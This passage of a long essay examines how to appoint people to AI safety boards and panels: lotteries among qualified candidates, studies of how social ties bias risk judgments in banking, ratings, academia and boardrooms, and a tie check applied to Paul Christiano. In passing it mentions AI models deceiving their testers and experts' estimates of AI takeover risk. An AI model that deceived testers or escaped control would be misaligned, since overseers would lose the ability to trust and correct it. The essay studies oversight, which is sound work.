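### Drawing lots among qualified candidates

For much of the eighteenth century, the University of Basel filled professorships by drawing lots among three shortlisted candidates, to stop a few powerful families from giving the posts to their relatives. Daniel Bernoulli, who became one of the century's great physicists, lost two of these draws in his early twenties and went to work in Russia. Leonhard Euler applied for the chair of physics at 19 and, by most accounts, was not shortlisted. He also went to Russia and became perhaps the most productive mathematician in history.

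Only Bernoulli's losses count against the lottery, because the committee had rejected Euler before the draw. How much ability a lottery sacrifices depends on how far apart the finalists are. If three candidates would score 90, 88 and 86 on a perfect test of ability, a random choice would score two points lower on average than the best candidate. If they would score 90, 60 and 60, the difference would be 20 points. An appointing authority should therefore use a lot only when it can't confidently say which finalist is best, and should leave weak candidates off the shortlist even if that leaves only two names.

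Selectors are often less able to rank good candidates than they think. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded. Ratings of the same application were no more similar than ratings of different applications. This suggests that close rankings among good applications are already partly luck. Panels may be much better at spotting poor applications, which the study didn't test.

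Some research funders use lotteries. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lot among proposals that a panel considers feasible and potentially transformative. When Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants, 63% of those who replied found the lottery acceptable for these grants, but only 40% found it acceptable for other kinds. Winners liked it more than losers did. An open call like the UN's could use the same method to make its final selection.

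A partial lottery may also affect how the winners behave. *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment with 864 participants. Some became group leaders because they had performed best, some by lot, and some by lot from among the best performers. Overconfident leaders chosen on performance alone acted more selfishly than overconfident leaders chosen by lot from among the best performers. The likely reason is that winning on performance alone confirms leaders' high opinion of themselves, whereas they have less to boast about if they know they were chosen over equally good rivals by luck.

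This matters for safety seats because a director who is too sure of their own judgment may ignore engineers' warnings. But the leaders in the experiment held power only briefly and over small sums. A trustee serves for a year or more among people who treat them as important, and could easily forget that they were chosen by lot.

The method may also change who applies. *Focal random selection closes the gender gap in competitiveness* (Berger, Osterloh and Rost, 2020) reports separate experiments in which capable women were more willing to enter a contest when the winner would be drawn at random from the top performers. If that carries over to real appointments, announcing a final lottery in advance could attract good candidates who would otherwise not compete against a famous name.

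### Random samples of the public in AI

AI companies and governments have asked samples of the public for advice, but none is publicly known to have used a lottery to fill a safety seat. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, which Anthropic used to train an experimental model. The same year, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 1,500 people from four countries to discuss online how chatbots should behave. In 2024 Belgium's government asked 60 residents, chosen by lot, for recommendations on AI in Europe.

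OpenAI published a similar exercise, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. More than 1,000 people around the world judged how a model should answer sensitive questions, and the company compared their judgments with the document that sets out how its models should behave. It then made some changes to the document and decided against others. OpenAI recruited these people for an online survey instead of drawing them from the whole population, so the sample leaves out anyone who doesn't do such surveys. Later in 2025, Stanford's lab ran a forum for several technology companies where people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

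Competence is hardly a problem in these exercises, because the organisers mostly asked questions for which ordinary people's opinions are the relevant evidence, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political argument. They did not ask participants to decide whether a model could deceive its testers. But the participants had very little power, since the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Unlike Moon's government in Korea, none of the AI companies promised in advance to respect the result.

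## Whether social closeness biases judgments about risk

A lottery stops people from giving seats to their friends, but it doesn't remove the social ties that members already have. A committee member may once have shared an office with the engineer whose model she is assessing, or have spent ten years among people who expect AI to end in disaster. Either could change how dangerous she thinks the model is.

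Most research on how social closeness affects judgment comes from banking, science and company boards, where researchers can find out later who judged well. Closeness has made judgments worse in some of these settings and better in others.

### Why connected people agree

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat together on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and in November 2023 they both voted to dismiss Sam Altman from OpenAI. Agreement like this has three possible explanations.

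- **Selection:** people with similar views seek each other out, so they would have agreed even if they had never met.
- **Influence:** they come to agree because they spend time together, trust each other or want to avoid a quarrel.
- **Information:** one of them knows something and tells the other, which brings both closer to the truth.

Why connected people agree should matter to an appointing authority. If they formed ties because they already thought alike, a rule against ties achieves little, since strangers can think alike too. If they influence each other, a panel of five may contain only two or three independent judgments. If they agree because they share information, a rule against ties makes the panel worse at its job.

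| Explanation | Did they agree before they met? | What if they meet by chance? | Does the tie make them more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Yes | Their views stay the same | No |
| Influence | Not necessarily | Their views converge | Not reliably |
| Information | Not necessarily | Their views converge | Yes |

All three explanations can be true of the same pair of people, so the best evidence comes from ties that arose by chance and from risks that somebody could check afterwards.

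Experts influence each other even when they aren't friends. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues ran an experiment with 247 faculty members at American medical schools reviewing research proposals. Some reviewers were more susceptible than others to their peers' opinions, which can bias a committee's decision.

Someone judging a friend's company or work may see the danger clearly and still let the friend off as a favour. Most of the studies below record only decisions, so they can't show whether closeness changed the person's belief about the risk or only what they decided.

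### Bank loans in Germany and India

A loan is a judgment about risk, and within a few years the bank knows whether the borrower repaid. *Rent Seeking in Elite Networks* (Haselmann, Schoenherr and Vig, 2018) studied lending between members of a prestigious, invitation-only service club in Germany. It matched the bankers and chief executives who belonged to 429 local branches between 1993 and 2015 to financial data from Germany's central bank.

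Firms run by club members may differ from other firms, so the researchers compared each firm's loans from a fellow member's bank with the same firm's loans from other banks in the same quarter, before and after its chief executive joined the club. The date of joining had little to do with the firm's performance, because each branch admits one member per industry and a place opens only when somebody retires.

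After a firm's chief executive joined a club, the firm's borrowing from a fellow member's bank grew by 37 percentage points more than its borrowing from other banks. A bank's return on loans to fellow members was 4.4 percentage points lower than on its loans to other firms in the same city. The gap was 2.7 points when comparing different banks' loans to the same firm. Club bankers charged about the same interest as other bankers, but they kept lending to failing firms after other banks had started to pull out. The firms mostly passed the extra money to their shareholders, often the chief executive, instead of investing it.

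Local elections provided another test, because German mayors often chair the supervisory board of the local state-owned bank. When a club member became mayor and took the chair, the bank's lending to firms in the same club branch grew by 49 points more than other banks' lending did. When a member became mayor but didn't get the chair, there was no such increase. Selection can't easily explain this, because the members had known each other for years and only their power over the bank had changed.

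Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2016), in *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, found nearly the opposite at a large state-owned bank in India. The bank regularly moved its branch heads around, so borrowers sometimes dealt with an officer from their own group and sometimes didn't. An officer and a borrower counted as the same group if they shared a minority religion or, among Hindus, an official caste category. The data covered almost three million borrowers over five years.

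Borrowers received 6.5% more in new loans when the loan officer belonged to their group. They were also 0.6 percentage points less likely to pay late, compared with an average late-payment rate of 8.6%. The better repayment continued after the officer had moved on, which suggests that officers weren't faking it by giving bad borrowers new loans to pay off the old ones.

Both studies also measured how evenly the officers and bankers spread their extra lending. Suppose ten firms look identical on paper, and a banker who knows nothing else about them lends each €1 million. A banker doing them a favour might lend each €1.5 million, which raises the average loan. A banker who knows them well might lend €2 million to the five sound ones and nothing to the rest, which widens the gap between the largest and smallest loans. In India, loans within a group varied more in size than other loans. In Germany,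 club bankers lent more to practically every firm in their branch, good or bad.

One likely reason for the difference is the kind of closeness involved. The Germans belonged to the same branch of a club, whereas the Indian officers and borrowers had probably never met and shared only a background. That background may have helped borrowers explain their circumstances and officers judge them. People presumably find it much easier to turn down a stranger who shares their religion than someone they will see at the next club meeting.

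Incentives also mattered. In Germany, young bankers at private banks, who still had careers to protect, made fewer of these loans than colleagues close to retirement. Banks in competitive areas also made fewer. Fisman and colleagues couldn't rule out every form of favouritism in India. They wrote in a VoxDev summary, *Does your cultural background affect your credit profile?*, that their findings apply most directly to Indian banking.

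A director on an AI company's safety committee is in a position more like the German banker's. The director deals with the same few executives for years, and it may take a long time for anyone to learn that a decision was too lenient. It is also worrying that the club bankers' particular weakness was failing to stop lending when warning signs appeared, because stopping at warning signs is a safety committee's main job.

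### Credit analysts with a new job in view

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and their analysts often leave to work for firms they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms, which should also have risen if the firms' finances had improved. The departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, and the ratings became less informative about the firms' credit quality.

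The same analysts didn't inflate their ratings of other firms, so they weren't simply optimists. Selection probably doesn't explain the inflated ratings either, since analysts who joined a firm because they had long admired it should have rated it generously all along.

The prospect of a better job can also improve an analyst's work. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who rated 24,406 securities between 2000 and 2009. The securities were bundles of loans that investment banks sold to investors. Kempf used later corrections by a separate team at Moody's to measure each analyst's accuracy. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank that sold such securities. Analysts also became more accurate when their chances of getting such a job rose for reasons outside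 their control, such as a wave of hiring.

However, Kempf found that being optimistic about a bank's securities made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank. ProMarket's account of the same research says that analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's.

In both studies, then, the harm was concentrated on one employer. This supports a ban on trustees taking jobs at the company they oversee, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did at Anthropic. It gives less support to a ban on joining any AI company, and that broader ban could also remove a reason for trustees to oversee well. However, the hope of a job probably does less to make trustees careful than it did for Moody's analysts, because employers could look up the analysts' accuracy records and trustees have no such record.

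### Choosing professors and funding research

Between 2002 and 2006, Spain used lotteries to choose the committees that decided which academics could become professors. Officials drew seven evaluators at random from everyone eligible in a field. Whether a candidate faced someone they knew was therefore partly chance, which makes this the closest thing to an experiment on the subject.

Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) used these draws in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* to measure how much connections affected promotions. The figures below come from their 2012 draft, which covered about 30,000 applications.

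| Who was on the committee | Increase in the candidate's chance of promotion |
|---|---|
| Their thesis adviser or a co-author | 78% |
| A colleague from the same university | 35% |
| A weaker link, such as someone who had examined a thesis with them | 19% |

About 10% of candidates succeeded, and having their former doctoral adviser on the committee raised a typical candidate's chance to roughly 18%. Only 22 of the 832 professors drawn to judge their own former doctoral students resigned from the committee.

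The researchers then looked at what the new professors published over the next five years. Those with a weak connection to a committee member did better than other successful candidates, which suggests that the evaluator knew something useful about them. Those with an adviser, co-author or colleague on the committee had weaker research records before and after their promotion. Their evaluators may have valued something that publications don't show, such as a willingness to help colleagues, but the researchers doubted that this could explain such a large advantage.

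*Promotion through Connections* (Bramoullé and Huremović, 2017) offers a way to separate favours from information when it isn't possible to wait five years to see how people turn out. The method uses only the candidates' records and the committee's decisions. It treats a candidate's grade as the sum of what is on paper and what only the committee can see. A favour adds a fixed bonus to the grade. Information can raise or lower the grade, so the decision depends less on the paper record. The table gives an example with made-up numbers.

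| Record on paper | No tie | Tie that brings a favour | Tie that brings information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| Average | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Strong | 88% | 95% | 73% |

The percentages are chances of promotion. A weak candidate gains equally from a favour and from information, so a study of only weak candidates couldn't show which one caused the gain. The effects differ for strong candidates. A favour helps them a little more, but information hurts them on average, because the committee sometimes learns that a person with an excellent CV isn't very good.

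Bramoullé and Huremović applied the method to the Spanish promotions, to similar ones in Italy, and to the promotion of provincial leaders in China. They found favours in all three. They also found that ties carried information about candidates for associate professorships, but not for full professorships or the Chinese posts. This makes sense, because less is known about people early in their careers.

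Candidates for safety seats are mostly senior people with long public records. If the pattern holds, a candidate's friend on the selection panel is more likely to do the candidate a favour than to tell the panel something new. The friend might know, though, whether the candidate would stand up to a chief executive, which few CVs reveal.

Closeness was more helpful in American medical research. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied how scientists on review committees at the US National Institutes of Health judged grant applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. This measures closeness of research topic, and the two may never have met.

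The committees had permanent members, who carried more weight, and temporary ones. In her 2013 draft, Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. To find out whether the committees had also rejected good projects, she matched the titles of applications to the applicants' later papers and counted the citations those papers received. She could do this because many applicants had nearly finished their research before they applied and published it even without a grant.

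Each extra permanent member who worked in an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by about 3%, roughly as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality did. Reviewers favoured their own subjects, but they were also better at telling good applications from bad ones in those subjects. Excluding them would have lowered the quality of the funded research by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). In the published version, Li concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, meaning that the benefits are only narrowly greater.

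Citations are an imperfect measure of quality here. If a whole field overrates one kind of research, its members will both fund it and cite it, and the citations will make their funding decisions look sound. Praise from other AI safety researchers likewise doesn't prove that someone's view of the danger is correct.

People can also be stricter about work close to their own field. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on applications closer to their own field. They may have had a better idea of where the weak points were, or wanted to hold back competitors. An alignment researcher on a safety committee might likewise be the hardest member to convince that a new safeguard works.

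### Directors who know the chief executive

Company boards are the nearest match to AI safety seats, but the evidence from them is weaker because companies don't choose directors at random. Directors are usually considered independent if they have no financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, also counted social ties, such as having gone to the same university. This reduced the share of independent boards in their sample from 87% to 62%.

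The boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less and linked the pay more closely to performance. Their decisions about whether to keep a chief executive also depended more on the company's performance. These results are consistent with friends being lenient overseers. But a powerful chief executive may be able to get both a friendly board and a large salary, in which case the friendships needn't have caused the high pay.

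A director who is friendly with the chief executive may also hear more. A director on better terms with Altman than Toner was might have known about ChatGPT's release beforehand, though that would have been useful only if the director was willing to act on it. Hwang and Kim measured pay and dismissals, so their results can't show whether directors who are friends with the chief executive spot dangers sooner.

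### Who works with whom in AI research

The best map of professional ties in AI comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). It covers two groups of researchers who both worry about harm. AI safety researchers mostly study deception, loss of control and threats to humanity's survival, while AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on these subjects from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted keywords to sort papers and authors into safety, ethics or a mixture.

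Roytburg and Miller found that, by their main measure, 83% of collaborations among safety and ethics researchers stayed within one field. The two fields were also further apart than expected by chance. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 17% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this comes from the general shape of the network. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists. This may overstate how many people work on both subjects, because a single stray keyword could put someone in the mixed group.

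The map shows who wrote papers together but not what they believed about risk. Researchers need co-authors who know the same methods, so they would cluster by subject even if everyone agreed about the dangers. But the map does suggest that a board which asks safety researchers to name candidates will mostly hear about other safety researchers.

### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, cover almost the whole possible range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at effectively zero.

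Field surveyed AI experts to find out where such differences come from. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least were the least worried. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field's respondents fell into two camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that they can't.

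The link between knowledge and worry fits all three explanations. People who read the arguments may have become worried because the arguments are good. They may have picked up both the worry and the vocabulary from colleagues. Or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about AI safety than people who thought the idea silly. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by surveying everyone once. They would have to follow the same people over time, starting before those people first encountered the arguments.

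In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk, had them examine each other's reasons for two months, and questioned them more than once. The institute reports that the concerned group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.12%. Rosenberg (2025) later published the project in a scientific journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

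The sceptics and the specialists exchanged arguments for two months, but neither group moved far towards the other. Missing information is probably not the main reason they disagree, because sharing it should have closed much of the gap.

The result is weaker evidence against social influence, because the participants were strangers who argued for a few weeks and then went back to friends and colleagues they had known for years, who may have shaped their views in the first place. The institute also picked participants because they disagreed so strongly, and the views of such people are probably harder to change than most. With only 11 people on each side, a small average change would have been hard to detect.

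If experts rarely change their minds about AI risk, a panel's conclusions depend largely on who is chosen for it. *Beetles, Biased Promotions, and Persistence of False Belief*, by Akerlof and Michaillat, uses a mathematical model to show that a profession may never get rid of a false belief if its senior members favour candidates who think as they do. In AI, the obvious place to look for this bias is a body that chooses its own members, such as Anthropic's trustees, although they have mostly replaced people from effective altruism with people from outside it.

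### Ties to laboratories and ties to the safety community

Critics of safety appointments mostly worry about ties to AI companies. Someone who owns shares in a company, hopes to work there or likes the people who run it has reasons to judge its models safe. Ties to the safety community could have the opposite effect. A researcher whose grants, reputation and friendships depend on AI being dangerous would put them at risk by deciding that it isn't.

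Both kinds of tie can also bring knowledge. A former employee may know which of a company's tests its engineers don't trust, and an alignment researcher may recognise a type of failure that nobody else on the committee has seen. Both groups are also self-selected by their prior views about risk, since people who think the danger is small seldom go into safety research, and people who think the companies are reckless seldom apply to work for them.

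These effects are hard to separate in one person, such as Paul Christiano. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists him among experts who put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%. He used to work at OpenAI, has spent years at the centre of the safety community, and knows the subject unusually well. His high estimate could reflect any of these things, or just his own reasoning, so it isn't clear evidence against the idea that ties to a laboratory make people complacent.

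No study appears to have shown that social ties cause people in AI safety seats to judge risks differently. The studies of bankers, analysts and professors make such an effect plausible, particularly for close personal ties and for people who hope for a job. But we can't tell from them how large the effect would be in AI, or whether ties to companies matter more than ties to the safety community. An appointing authority that screens for only one of these kinds of tie is assuming that it matters more.

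### A study that could find out

The expert panels would be the best place to test this, because they have enough members. The EU's panel has 60 and the UN's has 40, with Yoshua Bengio on both. A study could work like this:

1. **Record ties first.** Each member lists past and present jobs, grants, shares, co-authors and close friends, both at AI companies and at safety organisations.
2. **Give everyone the same 20 safety reports.** Some come from companies and some from outside testers such as METR or Apollo Research. For each member and each report, a lot decides whether the name of the organisation appears on it.
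3. **Ask for private forecasts.** The questions must have answers within a year, such as whether anyone will publicly break the model's safeguards within 90 days, or whether the company will raise its own risk rating.
4. **Form discussion groups by lot.** Members give new forecasts straight after the discussion, and again three months later.
5. **Score the forecasts** once the answers are in.

Showing members the company's name on some reports and hiding it on others would isolate the effect of a tie to the company. Suppose members put the chance of trouble at a company they have a tie to at 10% when they see its name and 16% when they don't. For companies they have no tie to, they say 14% with the name and 15% without. Seeing the name lowers their estimate by 6 points when they have a tie and 1 point when they don't, so the tie accounts for 5 points.

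The outcomes would then show whether those 5 points came from bias or knowledge. If trouble followed 16% of the time, the name had made these members too relaxed, whereas a rate of 10% would mean they had known something reassuring about the company. The same comparison using outside testers' reports would show whether people with friends in the safety community take its warnings too seriously.

Because people would be assigned to the discussion groups by lot, the groups would measure influence. To measure selection, the researchers could give the same reports to some of the 2,500 or so people who applied unsuccessfully to the UN panel. If the successful applicants were either more worried or less worried than the others from the beginning, the panel's views would partly reflect who was selected.

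A hundred members would be enough to detect a large effect, but not a small one. If half of them have a tie to one of the organisations, a quarter of the reports concern that organisation, and each forecast varies by about 15 points (one standard deviation) for unrelated reasons, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 6 points. With only five people, the size of Anthropic's trust, the effect would have to be more than 25 points to be detected as reliably, so this method can't measure bias on a single small board.

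Some members would recognise a company from the style of its report, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Members may also be more careful than usual if they know that researchers are studying their bias. The questions have to be about fairly ordinary failures, such as broken safeguards, because no one can score a forecast about human extinction. The study could therefore miss bias in how members judge the risk of losing control of AI.

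If the panels refused to take part in an experiment, they could still draw lots to decide which qualified members lead the assessment of each company, much as Spain did for its promotion committees. They would need to keep each member's private forecast and compare it with what happened later. After a few years, researchers could check whether companies were judged more leniently when the member leading the assessment had a friend there.

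## Checking a candidate's ties before and after appointment

Nobody has yet run such an experiment on an AI safety panel, so an appointing authority has to decide which ties to worry about without knowing how much they bias people. It can still identify a candidate's ties, work out which decisions each one affects, and agree on a remedy before announcing the appointment.

Open Philanthropy's staff often know the people they fund, so it has a routine for handling these ties. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* requires staff who investigate grants to list any family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and sources of income that might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. Lawyers then choose a remedy for each serious conflict, such as telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator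 off the case. Staff are not penalized for listing too much, but leaving something out can count as poor performance.

### The tie check

A similar check for a safety seat could have six steps.

1. Before considering any names, list the decisions the holder will make, such as approving releases, choosing outside testers and dealing with regulators. Write the rules on ties at the same time, so that nobody can suspect the authority of inventing one to get rid of a particular person. After Collin Burns's removal from the US testing centre, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards his former employer.
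2. Ask the candidate to list employers, grants, shares, regular co-authors, family and close friends in the field, boards they have shared with people they would oversee, and likely next jobs. A good question about next jobs is where they would apply if the seat disappeared tomorrow.
3. Have someone who didn't suggest the candidate compare the list with company registers, tax filings and publication records.
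4. Mark which decisions each tie affects.
5. Choose a remedy for each tie.
6. Count the decisions the candidate could still take part in. If they would have to miss more than about a fifth of the important ones, choose someone else.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The tie affects most of the seat's work and can't be ended, as when the candidate's wife runs the company | The body loses the candidate altogether |
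| Divestment | The tie is a shareholding | It does nothing about friendships |
| Recusal | The tie affects a few decisions that others can make | The others lose the candidate's expertise, and an even number of voters may deadlock |
| Waiting period | The candidate has just left a company or may soon join one | The seat may stay empty, or the person may go unpaid |
| Disclosure | The tie is old or weak | It may not change anyone's behaviour |

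Ian Hogarth sold most of his relevant AI investments when he took over Britain's taskforce. The White House instead gave David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, ethics waivers that let him work on AI policy while still holding AI investments. Kathleen Clark, a legal expert, told Michigan Public (2025) that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. Many of Sacks's friends in the technology industry defended him. A waiver may be sensible for a very small holding, but the authority granting it should publish its reasons and the size of the holding.

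### What formal independence tests miss

The best-known independence tests come from American stock exchanges. Under both Nasdaq and New York Stock Exchange rules, directors are not independent if, within the past three years, the company has employed them or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months for anything except board work. Having a close relative who is an executive there also counts against a director, and the exchanges treat anyone who shares the director's home as family.

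These fixed rules are easy to apply and leave little room for dispute. But they don't cover friends, co-authors, former teachers or a job the director hopes to get later. The exchanges also expect boards to consider other relationships that might matter, so directors have to judge their own colleagues.

In a case about the software company Oracle, the Delaware judge Leo Strine had to decide how much such relationships matter. Shareholders had accused four directors, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares when they knew bad results were coming. Oracle asked two newer directors, Joseph Grundfest and Hector Garcia-Molina, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. Their team interviewed 70 witnesses, and their 1,110-page report recommended dropping the case.

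Both investigators were professors at Stanford University. Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, described how closely the accused were linked to it:

- Michael Boskin was also a Stanford professor, and had taught Grundfest in the 1970s.
- Donald Lucas had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money. A research institute there, where Grundfest was a senior fellow, had named its conference centre after him.
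- Ellison had discussed paying for a scholarship programme at Stanford with a proposed budget of $170 million.

Lucas and Boskin had also recruited the two professors to Oracle's board. The report mentioned only a few of these links, and the rest came out when the shareholders' lawyers obtained documents and questioned witnesses.

Oracle argued that the professors were independent because they had tenure, so none of the accused could threaten their jobs. Strine disagreed, pointing out that nobody would let a man investigate his own brother just because neither needed the other's money. He didn't accuse the professors of bad faith, and thought Grundfest might even have been tougher on Boskin, his old teacher, than on a stranger. But he thought Grundfest would have found it hard to judge Boskin without thinking about their connection, and he refused to end the case because he considered that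 risk of bias too great. In a footnote, Strine disclosed his own small tie to Grundfest, having spoken at a course for directors that Grundfest ran.

The result depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. Oracle's committee had to prove that it was independent, and H2O's *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, a legal casebook, notes that the same social ties might not have been a problem earlier in a lawsuit. In *Beam v. Stewart*, a year later, the shareholder had that burden, and Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that being friends with Martha Stewart did not by itself stop directors of her company from judging her fairly.

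For appointments, the Oracle approach is better. A candidate should have to show that a close tie is harmless, because being turned down for a seat isn't a punishment and the authority can usually ask someone else.

Delaware moved the other way in 2025. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) requires courts to presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested in any deal to which they aren't a party, if the board finds that the director passes the stock exchange's test. Shareholders can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Friendship can still count, since the definition covers family, financial, professional, employment "or other" relationships. But being nominated by someone with an interest in the deal is not enough on its own.

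The presumption also applies when shareholders seeking to sue on a company's behalf argue that its board is too compromised to make that decision, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery issues first decision interpreting SB 21*. That stage comes before the one Oracle's case had reached, so the decision doesn't settle whether a committee like Oracle's would now survive. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026.

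The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, opposed the change to Delaware law. Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025) quotes its warning that exchange tests generally rely on questionnaires that directors fill in voluntarily and can therefore miss undisclosed conflicts. The law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect those questionnaires, but that won't help if the director left something out.

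Anthropic is a Delaware company and has been listed since November, so its board now has a legal reason to be satisfied with the exchange test, though the law allows it to apply a stricter one. The test doesn't apply to the trustees who choose most of that board, because they aren't directors. OpenAI's company isn't listed yet.

### Paul Christiano's ties

Paul Christiano is a difficult case for a tie check because he has links to many of the people and organisations that OpenAI's safety committee deals with. Some of these links go back to the March 2017 grant that brought Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, onto OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then OpenAI researchers, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy discussed the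 grant with its technical advisers but didn't say which ones.

Six years later the Amodeis were running Anthropic, and its board chose Christiano as one of the first trustees. Anthropic described the trustees as "financially disinterested", a term that doesn't cover friendship. The exchanges' rule on shared homes wouldn't have caught this tie unless the two men had still been living together shortly before his appointment.

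Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, where the testing organisation METR began as a project. He was once a METR board member and adviser but is no longer affiliated with it, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. In August 2026 METR published the first independent audit of a hack for which OpenAI was responsible. The target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported the audit the day after OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment.

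He would probably pass the exchanges' fixed rules at OpenAI, since he left the company in 2021 and says he owns none of its shares. A fuller check might produce something like this:

| Tie | Decisions it affects at OpenAI | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021 | Whether training methods he helped develop are safe enough | A second opinion from an expert who never worked there |
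| Promised not to disparage OpenAI when he left | Whether to criticise it in public | Written release from the promise, if it still applies |
| Founded the centre where METR began | Whether to hire METR and how far to trust its audits | Another committee member chooses the auditors |
| Served as an Anthropic trustee and once lived with its chief executive | Deals and disputes with Anthropic | Recusal from both |
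| Advises the US testing centre, CAISI | What to tell government testers | Recusal at both organisations, or leaving one |
| Could later work for OpenAI or a competitor | Almost everything | A waiting period |

None of these ties would justify excluding him, but the government post comes closest. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that post he stays out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Financial News describes a narrower promise that covers only government work related to OpenAI, including evaluations. Under the narrower version, he could still help test models from Anthropic or Google while governing their competitor. The Foundation's wording is more reliable because the Foundation appointed him, but CAISI should publish the terms itself because they govern his work there.

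The Foundation didn't announce a matching recusal for Christiano at OpenAI. OpenAI's safety committee may have to decide how much to tell CAISI about a dangerous model, and he would then have a role on both sides. He may also have learned confidential facts about rival models through his government work, and he would still know them if he recused himself. He gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust when he joined the US institute in 2024, but he kept his government post when he joined OpenAI's board in 2026.

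The Foundation says he is only an observer on the company's board, but Axios reported that he is a director. The difference also matters, because a director votes and owes legal duties to the company, while an observer normally does neither. The Foundation's version is again more likely to be right, but an observer still hears the discussion and can become close to the executives who attend.

### A rare expert or a small circle?

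Christiano's public statements suggest that he thinks for himself. On the day he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Constantin reported that by November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. The two one-year figures may not describe exactly the same event, but a director who had begun to protect the company would have little reason to give a higher one.

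There is also good evidence that a small circle keeps filling these seats. Of the three housemates in 2017, one was about to join OpenAI's board, another went on to run Anthropic, and the third has held seats at both companies and a senior post in government. Altman and Brockman reportedly kept Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy researcher, off OpenAI's board. She now assesses loss-of-control risks at METR, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*.

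AI safety was a tiny field ten years ago, so its best researchers were bound to know each other. But they may also share a blind spot. If people from one circle govern OpenAI, choose Anthropic's directors, advise the government's testers and run the outside audits, all four groups could miss the same mistake.

Oracle complained that a ruling against it would make it hard to recruit professors as directors. Strine replied that Stanford alone had 1,700 of them, and that universities without such close ties to the accused had many more. The AI safety field is much smaller, but the EU's open call found several alignment specialists. Christiano still looks like a good choice for OpenAI's committee, which needs someone with his technical knowledge. It is harder to see why he should also remain at CAISI, given how much work his recusals there rule out.

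### When disclosure makes things worse

Disclosing ties is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely suggested a value to each of them. Some advisers earned more if the person's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

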